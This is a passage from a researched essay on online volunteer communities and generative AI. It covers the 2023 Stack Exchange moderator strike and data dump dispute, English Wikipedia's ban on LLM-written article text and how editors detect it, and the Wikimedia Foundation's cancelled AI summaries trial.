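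According to the same former employee, trust returned slowly over the next three years. Machavity, a Stack Overflow moderator, wrote in 2023 that staff had "come a long way" since the Monica incident and praised one recent project for involving the community well. Then Dietrich left on 21 April 2023, the company laid off staff on 10 May, and the secret instructions followed less than three weeks later. The relationship had been improving before the company broke the kind of promise that had helped repair it, which differs somewhat from the long deterioration that Wu and colleagues describe.

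### The missing data dump

Two days into the strike, contributors found that the company had also stopped publishing the data dump, its free bulk copy of the network's posts. Until then, it had uploaded a new copy every quarter to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. One project used the dump to bring Stack Exchange answers to people without internet access, such as prisoners and researchers in Antarctica.

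Accounts of when the dump stopped differ. Wu and colleagues give March 2023 in their text, but their timeline dates chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar's push to shut it down to 7 June. The best evidence comes from AMtwo, the database engineer who switched off the upload and later published part of the conversation with Chandrasekar. Chandrasekar gave the instruction on 28 March. AMtwo warned that users would probably notice and suggested explaining the change to them first. Chandrasekar replied that they could make a plan with the community team "in the coming weeks". The company laid AMtwo off in May, and it had still not explained the change when a user noticed on 7 June that the June dump was missing.

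Jon Ericson (2023) writes in *The data dump diversion* that most of the company's developers found out at the same time. The chief technology officer said management had wanted to keep companies that build LLMs from misusing the data. Ericson doubted this would work, since those companies already had years of posts and could scrape the rest. After contributors and engineers inside the company protested, Beaudette promised to resume the uploads and said the company did not intend to restrict or charge community members.

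Wu and colleagues list the dump among the grievances that led to the strike, but it cannot explain why the strike began, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it on 5 June. It may well explain why people stayed out or joined later. Some contributors suspected it was a punishment for striking, but the decision was already more than two months old.

### What caused the strike

Wu and colleagues conclude that AI set off the strike but that the underlying cause was years of unilateral decisions by the company. They collected 2,070 messages by searching the network's policy site for threads on the strike, the negotiations, AI policy, moderation and the data dump, and they interviewed 14 people, including users, moderators and former employees. One former moderator told them that if the AI problem had come up in 2015, there would probably have been no strike, because people still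 trusted the company then.

The interviews are good evidence of how committed participants explained their actions, but weaker evidence of what caused the strike. Former employees gave much the same account as moderators. However, the interviews took place between August 2024 and April 2025, after further disputes over data and the company's 2024 partnership with OpenAI. People who had grown more distrustful since the strike could easily have overstated how distrustful they were before it. The researchers approached 195 people, partly through a Discord server that dated from the strike, and 24 replied. Moderators who saw no reason to strike probably had less reason to reply.

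The messages do not depend on memory in the same way, and they can show that people were angry about the past. But the researchers collected them only from 5 June 2023 onwards, so they can't show that trust had been falling steadily before then. Nobody can know what would have happened in 2015. Stocker, resigning in 2019, thought the company had been in decline since at least 2014.

From December 2022 to May 2023, Stack Overflow received large numbers of AI-generated answers, but the company supported the ban on them and there was no strike. In 2019 and early 2020, the company antagonised its moderators over matters unrelated to AI. Moderators resigned, wrote open letters and set a date for a strike, which they abandoned after the company became more conciliatory. In the summer of 2023, moderators were dealing with a large volume of AI answers and the company was overruling them, and this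 time they went on strike. So AI-generated content was not enough to cause a strike by itself, but the company's conduct nearly was. Three cases are not many, however, and by 2023 there had also been layoffs and a change of management.

The strikers' demands support the same conclusion. They set six conditions for returning to work. Two required the company to withdraw its AI policy and reveal the secret version. The other four were about honesty, openness and working with the community. A moderator of the Unix and Linux site, which had removed only a few AI-generated posts, joined the strike anyway and wrote that moderators would gladly have eased off suspensions for a while if the company had asked.

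Still, the AI policy mattered in its own right. In its notice, Charcoal said that SmokeDetector would stay off "until this AI policy is dropped" and mentioned no earlier grievances. Support for the strike also seems to have been strongest where there were the most AI posts. On Stack Overflow, which had to deal with thousands of them, nearly two thirds of active moderators struck, compared with roughly a quarter of all moderators across the network. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the network figure includes inactive moderators.

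The company described the dispute more narrowly, as dissatisfaction with its position on detection tools. That is hard to reconcile with the moderators' repeated statements that they barely used the tools. A second academic study, *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026), also treats the strike as a contest over power. It draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of governmentality, roughly how people in charge steer others' conduct, and describes how moderators used the site's own features to resist the company and bargain for more autonomy. The researchers set out to study power, though, so their work is not an independent test of whether power was the cause.

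On balance, the strike was mainly about being overruled, on a subject where being overruled was unusually harmful to the volunteers. If Stack Exchange had imposed a gentler AI policy in secret, volunteers would probably have resented it but perhaps not gone on strike. They would have fiercely opposed the May policy even if the company had proposed it openly as a draft. But negotiators later found a compromise on evidence within weeks, and with an open draft they might have found it before anyone stopped work.

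### Whether the agreement held

The settlement is only partly the step towards binding voice that Wu and colleagues see in it. The seven-day review obliges the company to listen to moderators but not to do what they want. The commitment on new features is weaker, since staff need only consider feedback along with other information. The vote on violations comes closer to binding voice because it would force the company to reverse a decision, but it applies only when the company has broken its formal agreement with the moderators. It would not have given contributors a veto over the OpenAI partnership, for example.

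The part about AI-generated posts has lasted best, as Stack Overflow still had its ban three years later. Relations with the company did not improve as much as the strikers had hoped. In *How to fix Stack Overflow*, LunarWatcher (2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators, complained of "a long series of poorly thought-through features and changes" since the original dispute, some related to AI and some not.

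The commitment on data fared worse. In July 2024 the company ended its regular uploads to the Internet Archive and prepared to distribute the data itself, as Heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reported. AMtwo accused it of breaking several promises, saying it had switched off the old system before the new one was ready and had never run the survey of dump users' needs that Beaudette had said it would. It was also trying to rule out commercial use, which the open licence allows. One contributor suspected that the company was still selling the data for AI and only wanted to stop AI developers from getting it free.

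Whether this violated the August 2023 agreement is debatable. The company had promised to keep providing the data free of charge, and contributors could still download it. But a copy on the company's own servers does little to protect contributors from the company, which is why many of them had valued the Internet Archive. Volunteers have since taken over the job, compiling and uploading Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), an unofficial copy of about 92 gigabytes, to replace what they call the "now-killed" official release.

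### Leaving for Codidact

Some contributors had stopped relying on the company long before this. After the Monica incident, a group of them began building Codidact, which is backed by a nonprofit. Some people used both sites for a few years and left Stack Exchange completely only in 2023. Several added "moved to Codidact" to their usernames to say goodbye and promote the new site. Their departures are some of the best support for Wu and colleagues' view that the trouble began before AI, because these people started to leave in 2019 rather than only recalling later that they had been unhappy then.

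Most contributors stayed. Codidact depends on volunteers in different time zones, and one of them told Wu and colleagues that a programming task had stalled because of work commitments and difficulty finding a time to talk. The open licence let Codidact copy Stack Exchange's old questions and answers, but it decided not to do so on a large scale because it had too few volunteers. Even a complete copy would not have brought the people who answer new questions. One contributor liked Codidact but stayed on Stack Exchange because there was "really nowhere else" with human experts answering in such an organised way.

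Other people moved to TopAnswers, a smaller alternative, or put their effort into personal blogs. A former moderator summed up the experience for Wu and colleagues: "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." This weakens the threat to leave. The company can lose some of its most committed contributors and still have by far the largest site, while those who go have to start again with a fraction of the people. Nor could they leave the AI question behind. Codidact's members were soon discussing it themselves, first on their software development site and then in *Should we have a network-wide policy against AI-generated answers?*

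## Does AI-written text do enough harm to justify Wikipedia's ban?

English Wikipedia's editors banned AI-written article text in March 2026, more than three years after Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT answers. In 2023 the Wikipedia community had considered a ban too harsh, because some experienced editors found chatbots useful for starting drafts. In January 2024 a proposed general policy on LLMs failed to win consensus.

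### From "too harsh" to a ban

In 2023 some editors founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who find and remove bad AI-generated text. One of its founders is Ellia Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby and appears in earlier reports as Ilyas Lebleu.

The first rule to pass, in August 2025, lets administrators immediately delete a page that an LLM evidently wrote and nobody reviewed. Removing an article normally takes about a week of discussion, during which the article stays online. Typical evidence of unreviewed LLM writing is a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or a reference to something that does not exist. One reviewer who supported the rule complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts", according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt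 ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* said that generating bogus content quickly was a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". Lebleu called the rule a "band-aid" because it covered only the most obvious cases.

Editors next adopted a two-sentence guideline on writing articles with large language models (LLMs), on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025). They accepted that LLMs "can be useful tools" but ruled out using them to create new articles from scratch. This left a large gap, because somebody could still paste ten machine-written paragraphs into an existing article. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

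Editors adopted Lebleu's proposed replacement on 20 March 2026. It prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Lebleu had doubted it would pass because the community had been divided before, according to an extract in The Living Library, but the few dozen editors who took part supported it overwhelmingly. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, an editor said that by then more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs and "editors were being overwhelmed".

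Wikipedia's consensus process probably explains much of this order. A general policy has to cover drafts, discussions, disclosure and penalties, and an editor who dislikes any one part has a reason to oppose the whole. Editors who find it too strict and editors who find it too lax can defeat it together, even if both would prefer it to having no rule. Editors could agree much more easily on deleting pages that nobody had read, because they could support that and still welcome carefully checked AI text.

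This explanation fits the March guideline less well because the guideline is broad. Editors call it a "near-blanket ban" in Wikipedia's essay on large language models. Its only limits were that it applied to article text and left out the uses people most wanted to keep. Opinion had also changed, after editors had spent two more years cleaning up AI text and an AI agent had edited articles by itself earlier that month.

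### What editors may still do

Editors may ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing and accept some after reviewing them, provided the LLM adds no content of its own. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that an LLM can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports the text. For example, if an editor writes that a drug "was associated with" fewer heart attacks and the chatbot shortens this to "reduced heart attacks", the sentence now makes a causal claim that the study may not support. The guideline at first allowed "refinements", while the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allows only "basic copyedits".

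Editors may also use an LLM to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that they must know the other language well enough to confirm that the translation is right, remove anything the AI invented, and check the original article's sources. 404 Media reported that some AI-translated articles had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences, and that others had added paragraphs based on completely unrelated material. Even so, a translation is easier to check than a newly generated article, because a bilingual editor can compare it with the original line by line instead of having only the sources to check it against.

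### The beetle with real footnotes

The Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* once contained AI-written paragraphs that cited publications in German and French. Both publications were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A reader who only checked that the publications existed would have been reassured. WikiProject AI Cleanup gives this example on its main page, and the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) retells it in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*.

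To discover this, somebody had to find both publications and read enough German and French to see what they were about. Under the project's cleanup guide, a volunteer should also check the same author's other recent additions and the article's first version, and can use a tool such as WikiBlame to find who added a passage. This can easily take hours, whereas a chatbot produces the paragraphs in seconds. An article on an obscure beetle also has few readers who would notice a mistake.

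Invented references are easier to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing, but they allowed some elaborate hoaxes in the early days. Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* describes a 2,000-word article about Amberlisihar, a nonexistent Ottoman fort supposedly built in 1466.

The best measurement of these errors comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, many of them university students. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff ran all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged 178, or just under 6%, all created after ChatGPT's release. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

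They had expected many invented sources, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that an article contained a plausible sentence citing a real, relevant source that did not include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

A sentence that fails verification may still be true, but the source it cites, though real, does not support it. This lack of support matters more on Wikipedia than in a signed textbook, because readers usually do not know who wrote an article and can judge it only by its footnotes.

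The figures lack a baseline. In an online thread that ColinWright (2026) started about the findings, one commenter pointed out that unsupported claims had always been rampant on Wikipedia and asked how often they occurred in articles that Pangram had not flagged. Wiki Education had not checked any of those, and its staff knew that every article they were reading had been flagged. Students who write everything themselves also misread sources. But a student who had read the sources would be unlikely to get nearly every citation wrong, so AI text is probably much worse. A blind comparison with student articles from before 2022 would measure the difference.

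Wiki Education's staff concluded that verifying the AI-written articles would take them far longer than researching and writing the articles themselves. This is a serious problem for Andrew Lih's suggestion that a poor machine-written draft can help by giving people something to correct. His suggestion works for clumsy prose or an obvious omission, which an editor can see on the page, but when the footnotes are wrong, the editor has to redo the research.

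The extra work also falls on people other than the contributor who created it. In their essay on LLMs, editors describe an "informal social contract" under which each contributor takes enough care that others need not clean up afterwards. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article saves an afternoon of work, but another person has to spend at least that long fixing it. Editors disagree about the harm, however. When Wiki Education proposed several of the worst articles for deletion, other Wikipedians removed the deletion notices.

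### How much AI text is there?

Researchers at Princeton University made the first widely cited estimate. They ran about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 through AI detectors, which flagged about 5%. They had set the detectors to wrongly flag about 1% of articles written before chatbots, so about one percentage point of the 5% could be false alarms. The detectors will also have missed some AI text, and the researchers presented their figure as a lower bound. Some of the flagged articles were on innocuous subjects, and their writers had probably used AI only as a writing aid. Others promoted businesses or political interests.

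Detectors later put the share of AI text among new articles and drafts higher, at about 20% at the end of 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. These estimates are not good evidence that the problem quadrupled and then began to shrink, because the later figures include drafts, which newcomers often write and which may never become articles, while the Princeton sample contained only articles. Different detectors, or the same one with a different threshold, can also give quite different results for the same text.

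The fall was already visible in early 2026, so the March 2026 ban can explain little of it. The November guideline and an automatic filter for possible AI text, which editors switched on in December, could both have contributed. Speedy deletion might also lower the figure, because articles that administrators have already removed may not be counted. People may also have learned to disguise AI text, which would lower the measured share even if the real share stayed the same.

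Wiki Education's programmes provide better evidence of cause and effect, because the organisation knows what it told participants and when. The share of student text that Pangram flagged rose steadily after ChatGPT's release and peaked in the spring of 2025. In the autumn term, staff began telling participants never to paste in text from a chatbot, checking edits almost as soon as participants made them, and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. The share then dropped to just over 10% by the first half of 2026, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Most of the text still being flagged was in exercises and private drafts.

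Staff had expected about 25% of the autumn participants to add AI text to live articles, based on the earlier trend, but only 5% did. They had only that trend for comparison, which is a weak substitute for a control group. Still, the drop came soon after the intervention and several months before the ban, so guidance and quick feedback seem to have worked without a site-wide prohibition. But these participants had instructors, a training module and someone watching their edits. Most newcomers to Wikipedia have none of those, and many will not know the rule exists.

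### How volunteers find it

Lebleu explained in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* (2024) that the founders of WikiProject AI Cleanup had noticed odd writing in articles and found they could reproduce it with ChatGPT. Identifying phrases ChatGPT often used let them spot the worst articles quickly.

In October 2026, *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI at Inria in Rennes. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of the interview, lists the early signs of AI writing as phrases like "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage", along with stray concluding sections. Those phrases have since become less useful, and by 2025 volunteers were relying more on sentence structure, such as too many lists of three. Several such signs together can suggest AI writing,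 but one alone proves nothing. Volunteers also look at behaviour, since nobody can write five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes.

Wikipedia editors publish their list, "Signs of AI writing", as advice with no official force, while Stack Exchange's moderators kept theirs secret. Publishing the list lets accused editors see and dispute the basis for the accusation, but it also shows anyone who wants to hide AI text what to remove.

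Software does some of the searching. Wikipedia's edit filter compares every edit with a set of conditions and logs the matches. It has looked for possible AI-generated text since December 2025 and for citations that seem to come from a chatbot since 16 September 2026. Since 24 September 2026, the editing software has also warned users when it detects hidden metadata that text copied from the major chatbots often contains. The warning should help with honest newcomers who have never heard of the ban, but it will not stop anyone who ignores it or removes the metadata before pasting.

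Volunteers can report cases they cannot handle alone to a public noticeboard. The cleanup guide encourages them to talk to a suspected editor first, explain the rules and ask if they are unsure. 林 notes that even a very high AI-detector score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion.

### False accusations

Some people write like chatbots, partly because chatbots were trained on human writing, much of it from Wikipedia. Under the March guideline, style alone cannot justify sanctions against an editor. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles* reports that reviewers should instead look at the person's editing record and whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content rules.

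An accusation of using AI can be unpleasant even when no sanction follows. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion among people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. The Arbitration Committee dismissed the editor's complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation's safety team rejected another without giving a reason. The same editor describes a dispute over an article about Fern Cave, a California site that matters to Modoc culture. The article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI. The person enforcing the rule had also hidden text in a message to catch the author if they were pasting the discussion into a chatbot, but it didn't catch anything.

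This is one side's account, from someone whose complaints had failed. It does not show how common such cases are, and nobody seems to have a reliable count, just as nobody had one at Stack Exchange in 2023.

Detectors seem to have improved since then. Researchers from Princeton, the University of Mississippi and Wiki Education used Pangram to check student edits made between 2015 and ChatGPT's release, without giving it the dates, and it classified every edit as human. The detectors that Stack Exchange tested had wrongly flagged about a third of old posts. Pangram gives Wiki Education its service for free, but the test is simple and others could repeat it. The test is less informative about false accusations outside university courses. Pangram also made mistakes with outlines and bibliographies, which contain little ordinary prose. It sometimes flagged students who had only copied a section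 from an existing Wikipedia article, because an earlier editor had used AI to write that section.

Second-language writers are probably at the greatest risk. Older detectors often mistook their writing for AI text, and human readers may do the same. They also have the best reason to use the copyediting exception, and it is hard for writers to tell where that exception ends. Many of Wiki Education's participants said they had "just" used Grammarly, a writing assistant, to copyedit. Staff found that its smallest corrections never set off Pangram, but text from its more advanced features did. A student who clicks "improve this paragraph" may believe the words are still their own. Wiki Education discourages even the AI copyediting that Wikipedia allows.

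Asking about sources is much fairer than asking about style, because innocent people can't prove that they didn't use a chatbot, but they can point to the passage they relied on if they have read the source. When Pangram flags text in a live article, Wiki Education removes it and asks the participant to quote the source for each claim. If they can, the text is allowed, and if not, staff ask them not to put it back. Many students had sworn to their instructors that they had written the text themselves, but after trying to verify the text, many instructors concluded that there was a problem whether or not the students had written it.

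### Would better models change the case?

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, acknowledged in June 2026 that newer AI models invented things less often, but he still called the problem "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

By September, people who worked with AI text every week were describing a more specific weakness in how it matched claims to sources. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer and a long-time Wikipedia editor, told a panel that current models could produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that connecting a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) also quotes Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College and had always found something that failed verification in the student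 text that Pangram flagged. In October, Lebleu said that AI now finds real sources but misdescribes their contents. Another volunteer had built an AI tool to check citations against claims, though Lebleu said it made mistakes too.

So the errors have become harder to notice. An editor can expose an invented book in a minute, but checking whether a real book supports a claim requires finding and reading the relevant pages. A model that makes half as many mistakes could still cause as much work if each one takes twice as long to find. And if the error rate halves while people submit three times as much text, editors have 50% more errors to clean up.

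These observations are weaker evidence about the best models than they seem. Wunsch was looking for any failure in text already under suspicion, and a determined reader could find one in plenty of human writing. Students mostly use ordinary chatbots, often asking for a finished paragraph with references, which is a different task from giving a strong model the full text of ten sources and telling it to write only what they support. Wiki Education's staff wrote in January that their findings from 2025 might not hold throughout 2026. Matching claims to sources looks like a problem developers can solve, and a program that did it reliably would be just as useful for checking human editors.

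Other problems would remain even if every footnote were accurate. Wunsch noticed that chatbots tend to use free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship, so an article could give a poor account of its subject even if every sentence were correct. Ross also worried about manipulation. Writing in Wikipedia's neutral style used to take some effort, which deterred people who wanted to promote a product or a cause. AI removes that obstacle, and better models make this kind of manipulation easier. Even obscure articles have become worthwhile targets because chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly.

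Some editors would object to machine-written articles even if they were accurate. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it was "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans" and hoped that readers would come to see the advantages. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) presents the ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". More accurate models would not remove this objection, but it is harder to defend to readers, who may care more about whether an article is accurate than about who wrote it. The guideline gives only the practical reason, that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies.

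The ban is reasonable for now on that practical ground, but it forbids more than it needs to. Wiki Education thinks long-time, daily editors are unlikely to paste in a chatbot's text without checking it. An editor who checks every sentence does no obvious harm, but the ban stops that editor too. The argument for applying it to everyone is that other volunteers cannot tell careful use from careless use without checking the text themselves. Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the rule for being simple and clear, while another veteran editor, David Lovett, thought it was not strict enough.

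A less restrictive rule, based on Wiki Education's procedure, would let AI-assisted text stay if its author supplied the supporting passage for every claim. The person who saved time by using a chatbot would then do the checking. Wiki Education can insist on this because it has paid staff and its participants have a course to finish. On Wikipedia itself, many people who paste in an article never come back to answer questions about it, and volunteers would still have to read the quoted passages. If software could do most of that reading reliably, Wikipedia would have much less reason to ban AI text from editors who are willing to show their sources.

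## May a host add AI features without the volunteers' agreement?

English Wikipedia's editors decide what goes into an article, but the Wikimedia Foundation runs the software that displays it. In June 2025, nine months before editors banned AI-written article text, the Foundation announced a trial that would show some readers machine-written summaries above the editors' own introductions. It called off the trial less than two days later. Stack Exchange, Inc., Reddit, Inc. and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, went ahead with their own AI features.

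### What readers would have seen

The feature, Simple Article Summaries, would have restated an article in about five plain sentences. According to Engadget's *Wikipedia cancels plan to test AI summaries after editors skewer the idea*, the Foundation generated the text with Aya, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. Aya is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it on their own machines.

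Readers would have seen the summaries only if they opted in. A banner would have offered that choice to a small share of visitors to the mobile site, and those who accepted would have found a closed box on some articles, which they could tap to open. In the design on the Foundation's MediaWiki project page, the open box carried an "unverified" tag because no editor had checked the text. The tag was to change to "verified" after an editor's check, but the Foundation had left the question of how editors would check or correct summaries to a later experiment.

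The Foundation told editors that the trial would involve 10% of mobile readers for two weeks. The schedule on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the Foundation's engineers plan their work, was to show the banner to 1% of readers on 9 June and 10% on 11 June, then switch everything off on 30 June.

The trial never began, although 404 Media described it as an experiment "that showed users AI-generated summaries" and Engadget had to correct its own story on 13 June. The project page gives only the plan, but the engineers' log in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Summaries pilot to 20% of anonymous mobile users for 5341 articles* (2025) settles the question. On 28 May they found they had missed a step, which made 9 June the earliest possible launch date. The Foundation paused the project on 4 June, and staff later closed the task as "declined". (The 20% in the title dates from the day of the pause, and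 the task's own description still says 10%.)

The Foundation had already tested the summaries in December 2024 on users of an experimental browser extension, and this may have added to the confusion. Those users opened the summary on about 8% of the page views that offered one.

### Whom the Foundation had asked

The Foundation had consulted volunteers before June 2025. In August 2024 it held a session at Wikimania, the movement's annual conference, on using AI to rework existing articles for readers. The volunteers there saw potential in the idea but wanted some editorial control and clear labels on anything AI had produced. They did not want much work before publication, and most groups preferred to correct or flag problems afterwards.

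That is weak evidence of support among editors generally, because people who attend a conference session on AI features are probably more interested in them than most. It is even weaker evidence of support for the June trial, which offered no way to correct a summary. In March 2025 a staff member also raised the idea on a Wikipedia discussion page, but nobody replied.

By late May the engineers had a nine-step plan. They would install the feature for testing, check that it recorded data properly and set up the banner. Telling editors was the fourth step, and turning on the banner was the fifth. None of the steps allowed for editors refusing the feature. The team's standard form had a heading for whether the change needed "an announcement or discussion", and the only entry under it was a reminder to announce the change in the technical newsletter.

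According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Summaries* (2025), the Foundation also surveyed editors to start a conversation about how to moderate AI summaries, offering the survey to 20% of logged-in users on English Wikipedia from 3 June. In its announcement, the Foundation had promised to ask for views on the project overall. But editors who took the survey complained on *Village pump (technical)*, Wikipedia's discussion page for software, that it gave them almost no way to reject the idea. The survey's last page also reversed the order of the answers, and at least one opponent nearly voted in favour by mistake.

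Some editors thought the Foundation had hidden the survey from them, and one suggested filling it in hundreds of times. Another, WhatamIdoing, defended the random sample because only about one registered editor in 500 ever posts on the village pump pages. That is a good reason to use a sample, but even representative respondents can't reject a proposal if the questions are mainly about how to carry it out.

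### Why editors objected

The first three editors to reply to the announcement on 2 June all began with "Yuck". About 85 people had joined the discussion by the evening of 4 June, and most were opposed. Better AI models would resolve only some of their objections.

The objection about accuracy was the easiest to check. The Foundation had published one sample, a summary of the article on dopamine. An editor who signs as CMD found that the article supported only one of the summary's five sentences. For example, the summary said that dopamine creates "a sense of pleasure", but the article described this as a popular belief that pharmacologists no longer hold. They think dopamine makes a reward seem worth pursuing.

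In October 2024 the Foundation had tested a summary of the same article with eight people, who reported high trust in it. If they saw the same text, they trusted a summary that mostly did not match its source. Favourable ratings from readers, including the three quarters who found summaries useful in the browser test, are therefore poor evidence that the summaries were good.

A better model would probably fix most of this. One editor gave the dopamine article to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that every point in the model's summary was in the article's introduction. Another asked Gemini about Genghis Khan, whose article they had written, and counted two mistakes in 162 words. These were single tests of models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Summarising is also easier than writing an article with references, because the model is given all the material it needs. Wikimedia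 Foundation researchers called automatic simple summaries "an unsolved problem" when they developed a way to evaluate models for the task, but this objection is likely to keep getting weaker.

The problem of outdated summaries is harder to solve with a better model. Editors change articles constantly, so a summary checked on Monday may be wrong by Friday. Software can write a new one in seconds, but a person has to check it before the "verified" tag is accurate.

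Many editors were more worried about Wikipedia's reputation. They thought people valued it because humans still wrote it, and one predicted that thousands would hear about the test on social media and never learn that it had ended. Early news reports partly supported this prediction, since they described the test as though it had already started. Accurate summaries would not remove the worry, because it concerns what people believe about Wikipedia. But nobody had measured how readers would react, and WhatamIdoing pointed out that a surprising share of them do not remember that they are reading Wikipedia.

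Editors also objected to text they could not change. The introduction to a disputed article may take weeks of argument to settle, and at the time editors were holding a request for comment on the opening sentence of "Gaza genocide". A machine-written paragraph would have covered the same disputed subject in words nobody had agreed on. Making the text more accurate would help little, because the editors disagree about what an accurate sentence would be.

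An edit button would answer that objection but would leave volunteers with a second introduction to maintain. An editor called Cryptic compared this to Wikipedia's short descriptions, the one-line labels that appear under article titles in search results. Software had generated many of them years earlier, they were often bad, and volunteers were only now catching up with the corrections. Others asked why an article needed two summaries, since editors could still, before the ban, use the AI's paragraph as the introduction if it was better than theirs.

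The Foundation claimed the right to decide because the summaries were a software feature. Femke, an editor, thought many technical articles were far too difficult and saw some promise in the idea, but opposed the test because "the foundation cannot dictate content". That objection seems right, because a summary about dopamine makes factual claims under Wikipedia's name, unlike a new menu. Legal risk may justify a host's veto, but it is a much weaker reason for adding text that volunteers will have to defend.

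Finally, editors were angry that the Foundation had not properly asked them. The announcement said staff had been "discussing" the idea and linked to the March post, where only the employee who wrote it had taken part. An early RfC, unlike better technology, would have helped with this complaint. It would probably have ended in a refusal, though, since many of those who commented did not want AI-written text on Wikipedia in any form.

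A few editors thought the opposition had gone too far. Matma Rex argued that readers were already getting summaries of Wikipedia from AI companies, and that a version on the site could at least carry proper warnings and let editors override bad summaries. TheDJ found it "very problematic" that the Foundation could not run even a two-week experiment. This is a serious drawback, because without a trial nobody finds out whether readers want the feature. Another editor replied that readers had not agreed to be test subjects, but the trial was opt-in. A fairer criticism is that someone who taps on a "simple summary" doesn't expect most of it to lack support in the article.

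### What the Foundation did next

On 4 June Olga Vasileva, the product manager, wrote that "we could have done a better job introducing this idea" and opening the conversation in March. Vasileva announced the pause and said the Foundation was looking for ways to help new generations learn from Wikipedia as internet use changed. The Foundation would not introduce summaries "without editor involvement", and any future AI-adapted content would need a system for editors to moderate it. Many editors thanked Vasileva and then asked the Foundation to cancel the project.

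The Foundation was less apologetic in its statement to Engadget, describing the dispute as an example of its usual process of building a prototype and then asking volunteers what they think. Some editors objected to that order. Polygnotus, one of the most vocal, had urged the Foundation to involve them during brainstorming, because changing course is hard after months of work. The Foundation also said it had no plans to continue the experiment "at the moment". A staff member wrote in the engineers' log that work on summaries was "indefinitely paused".

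The summaries had never fitted well with the Foundation's own AI strategy, published in April 2025. The strategy was to reduce volunteers' workload instead of automating away their work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*, but summaries would have given editors more to check. Tone Check, the other AI feature the Foundation was working on in June 2025, fitted the strategy better because it warns people when their own wording sounds promotional. The warning about pasted chatbot text, which the editing software has shown since September 2026, also fits better because it helps editors enforce a rule they made themselves. Editors had accepted AI in such supporting roles for years, for instance in bots that remove vandalism.

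None of this helps a reader who finds the dopamine article too hard. On the day of the pause, WikiProject AI Cleanup founder Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, suggested that volunteers write simple summaries for technical articles themselves. Another editor warned that these would need maintenance on top of the introductions, short descriptions and Simple English edition that Wikipedia already had.

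Levivich, who wanted the Foundation to keep experimenting, proposed having an AI system compare its own summary with an article's existing introduction and post suggested improvements on the article's discussion page. Levivich tried this on a short summary of the 1880 Republican National Convention. ChatGPT's comparison produced several possible additions, such as the names of the party's rival factions. Editors could accept or ignore each suggestion, but would again need time to check them.

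### Hosts that went ahead

In late July 2023, while its moderators were still on strike, Stack Exchange, Inc. announced OverflowAI, a set of AI features that included AI-written answers based on Stack Overflow's posts. The strike settlement a few days later gave volunteers little power over such features, since staff only had to consider their feedback. In 2025 the company launched AI Assist, a chatbot that answers programming questions on Stack Overflow, though contributors were still not allowed to post AI-generated answers.

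This apparent double standard has a reasonable defence. Someone who asks a chatbot knows that a machine is answering, whereas an AI answer among the ordinary posts looks like a person's work and takes up moderators' time. But the chatbot draws questions away from the contributors and relies on answers they wrote, so they had good reason to want more than a chance to comment.

In December 2024, Reddit, Inc. introduced Reddit Answers, which answers users' questions based on posts and comments from across the site and links to them. The company later began showing suggested answers under ordinary discussions too. In October 2025, a user found that one of these, under a thread in a subreddit for family doctors, recommended treating pain with kratom, a plant-based drug with opioid-like effects. Moderators could not turn the feature off in their own subreddits. In response, Reddit stopped showing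 the suggestions beside discussions of sensitive topics.

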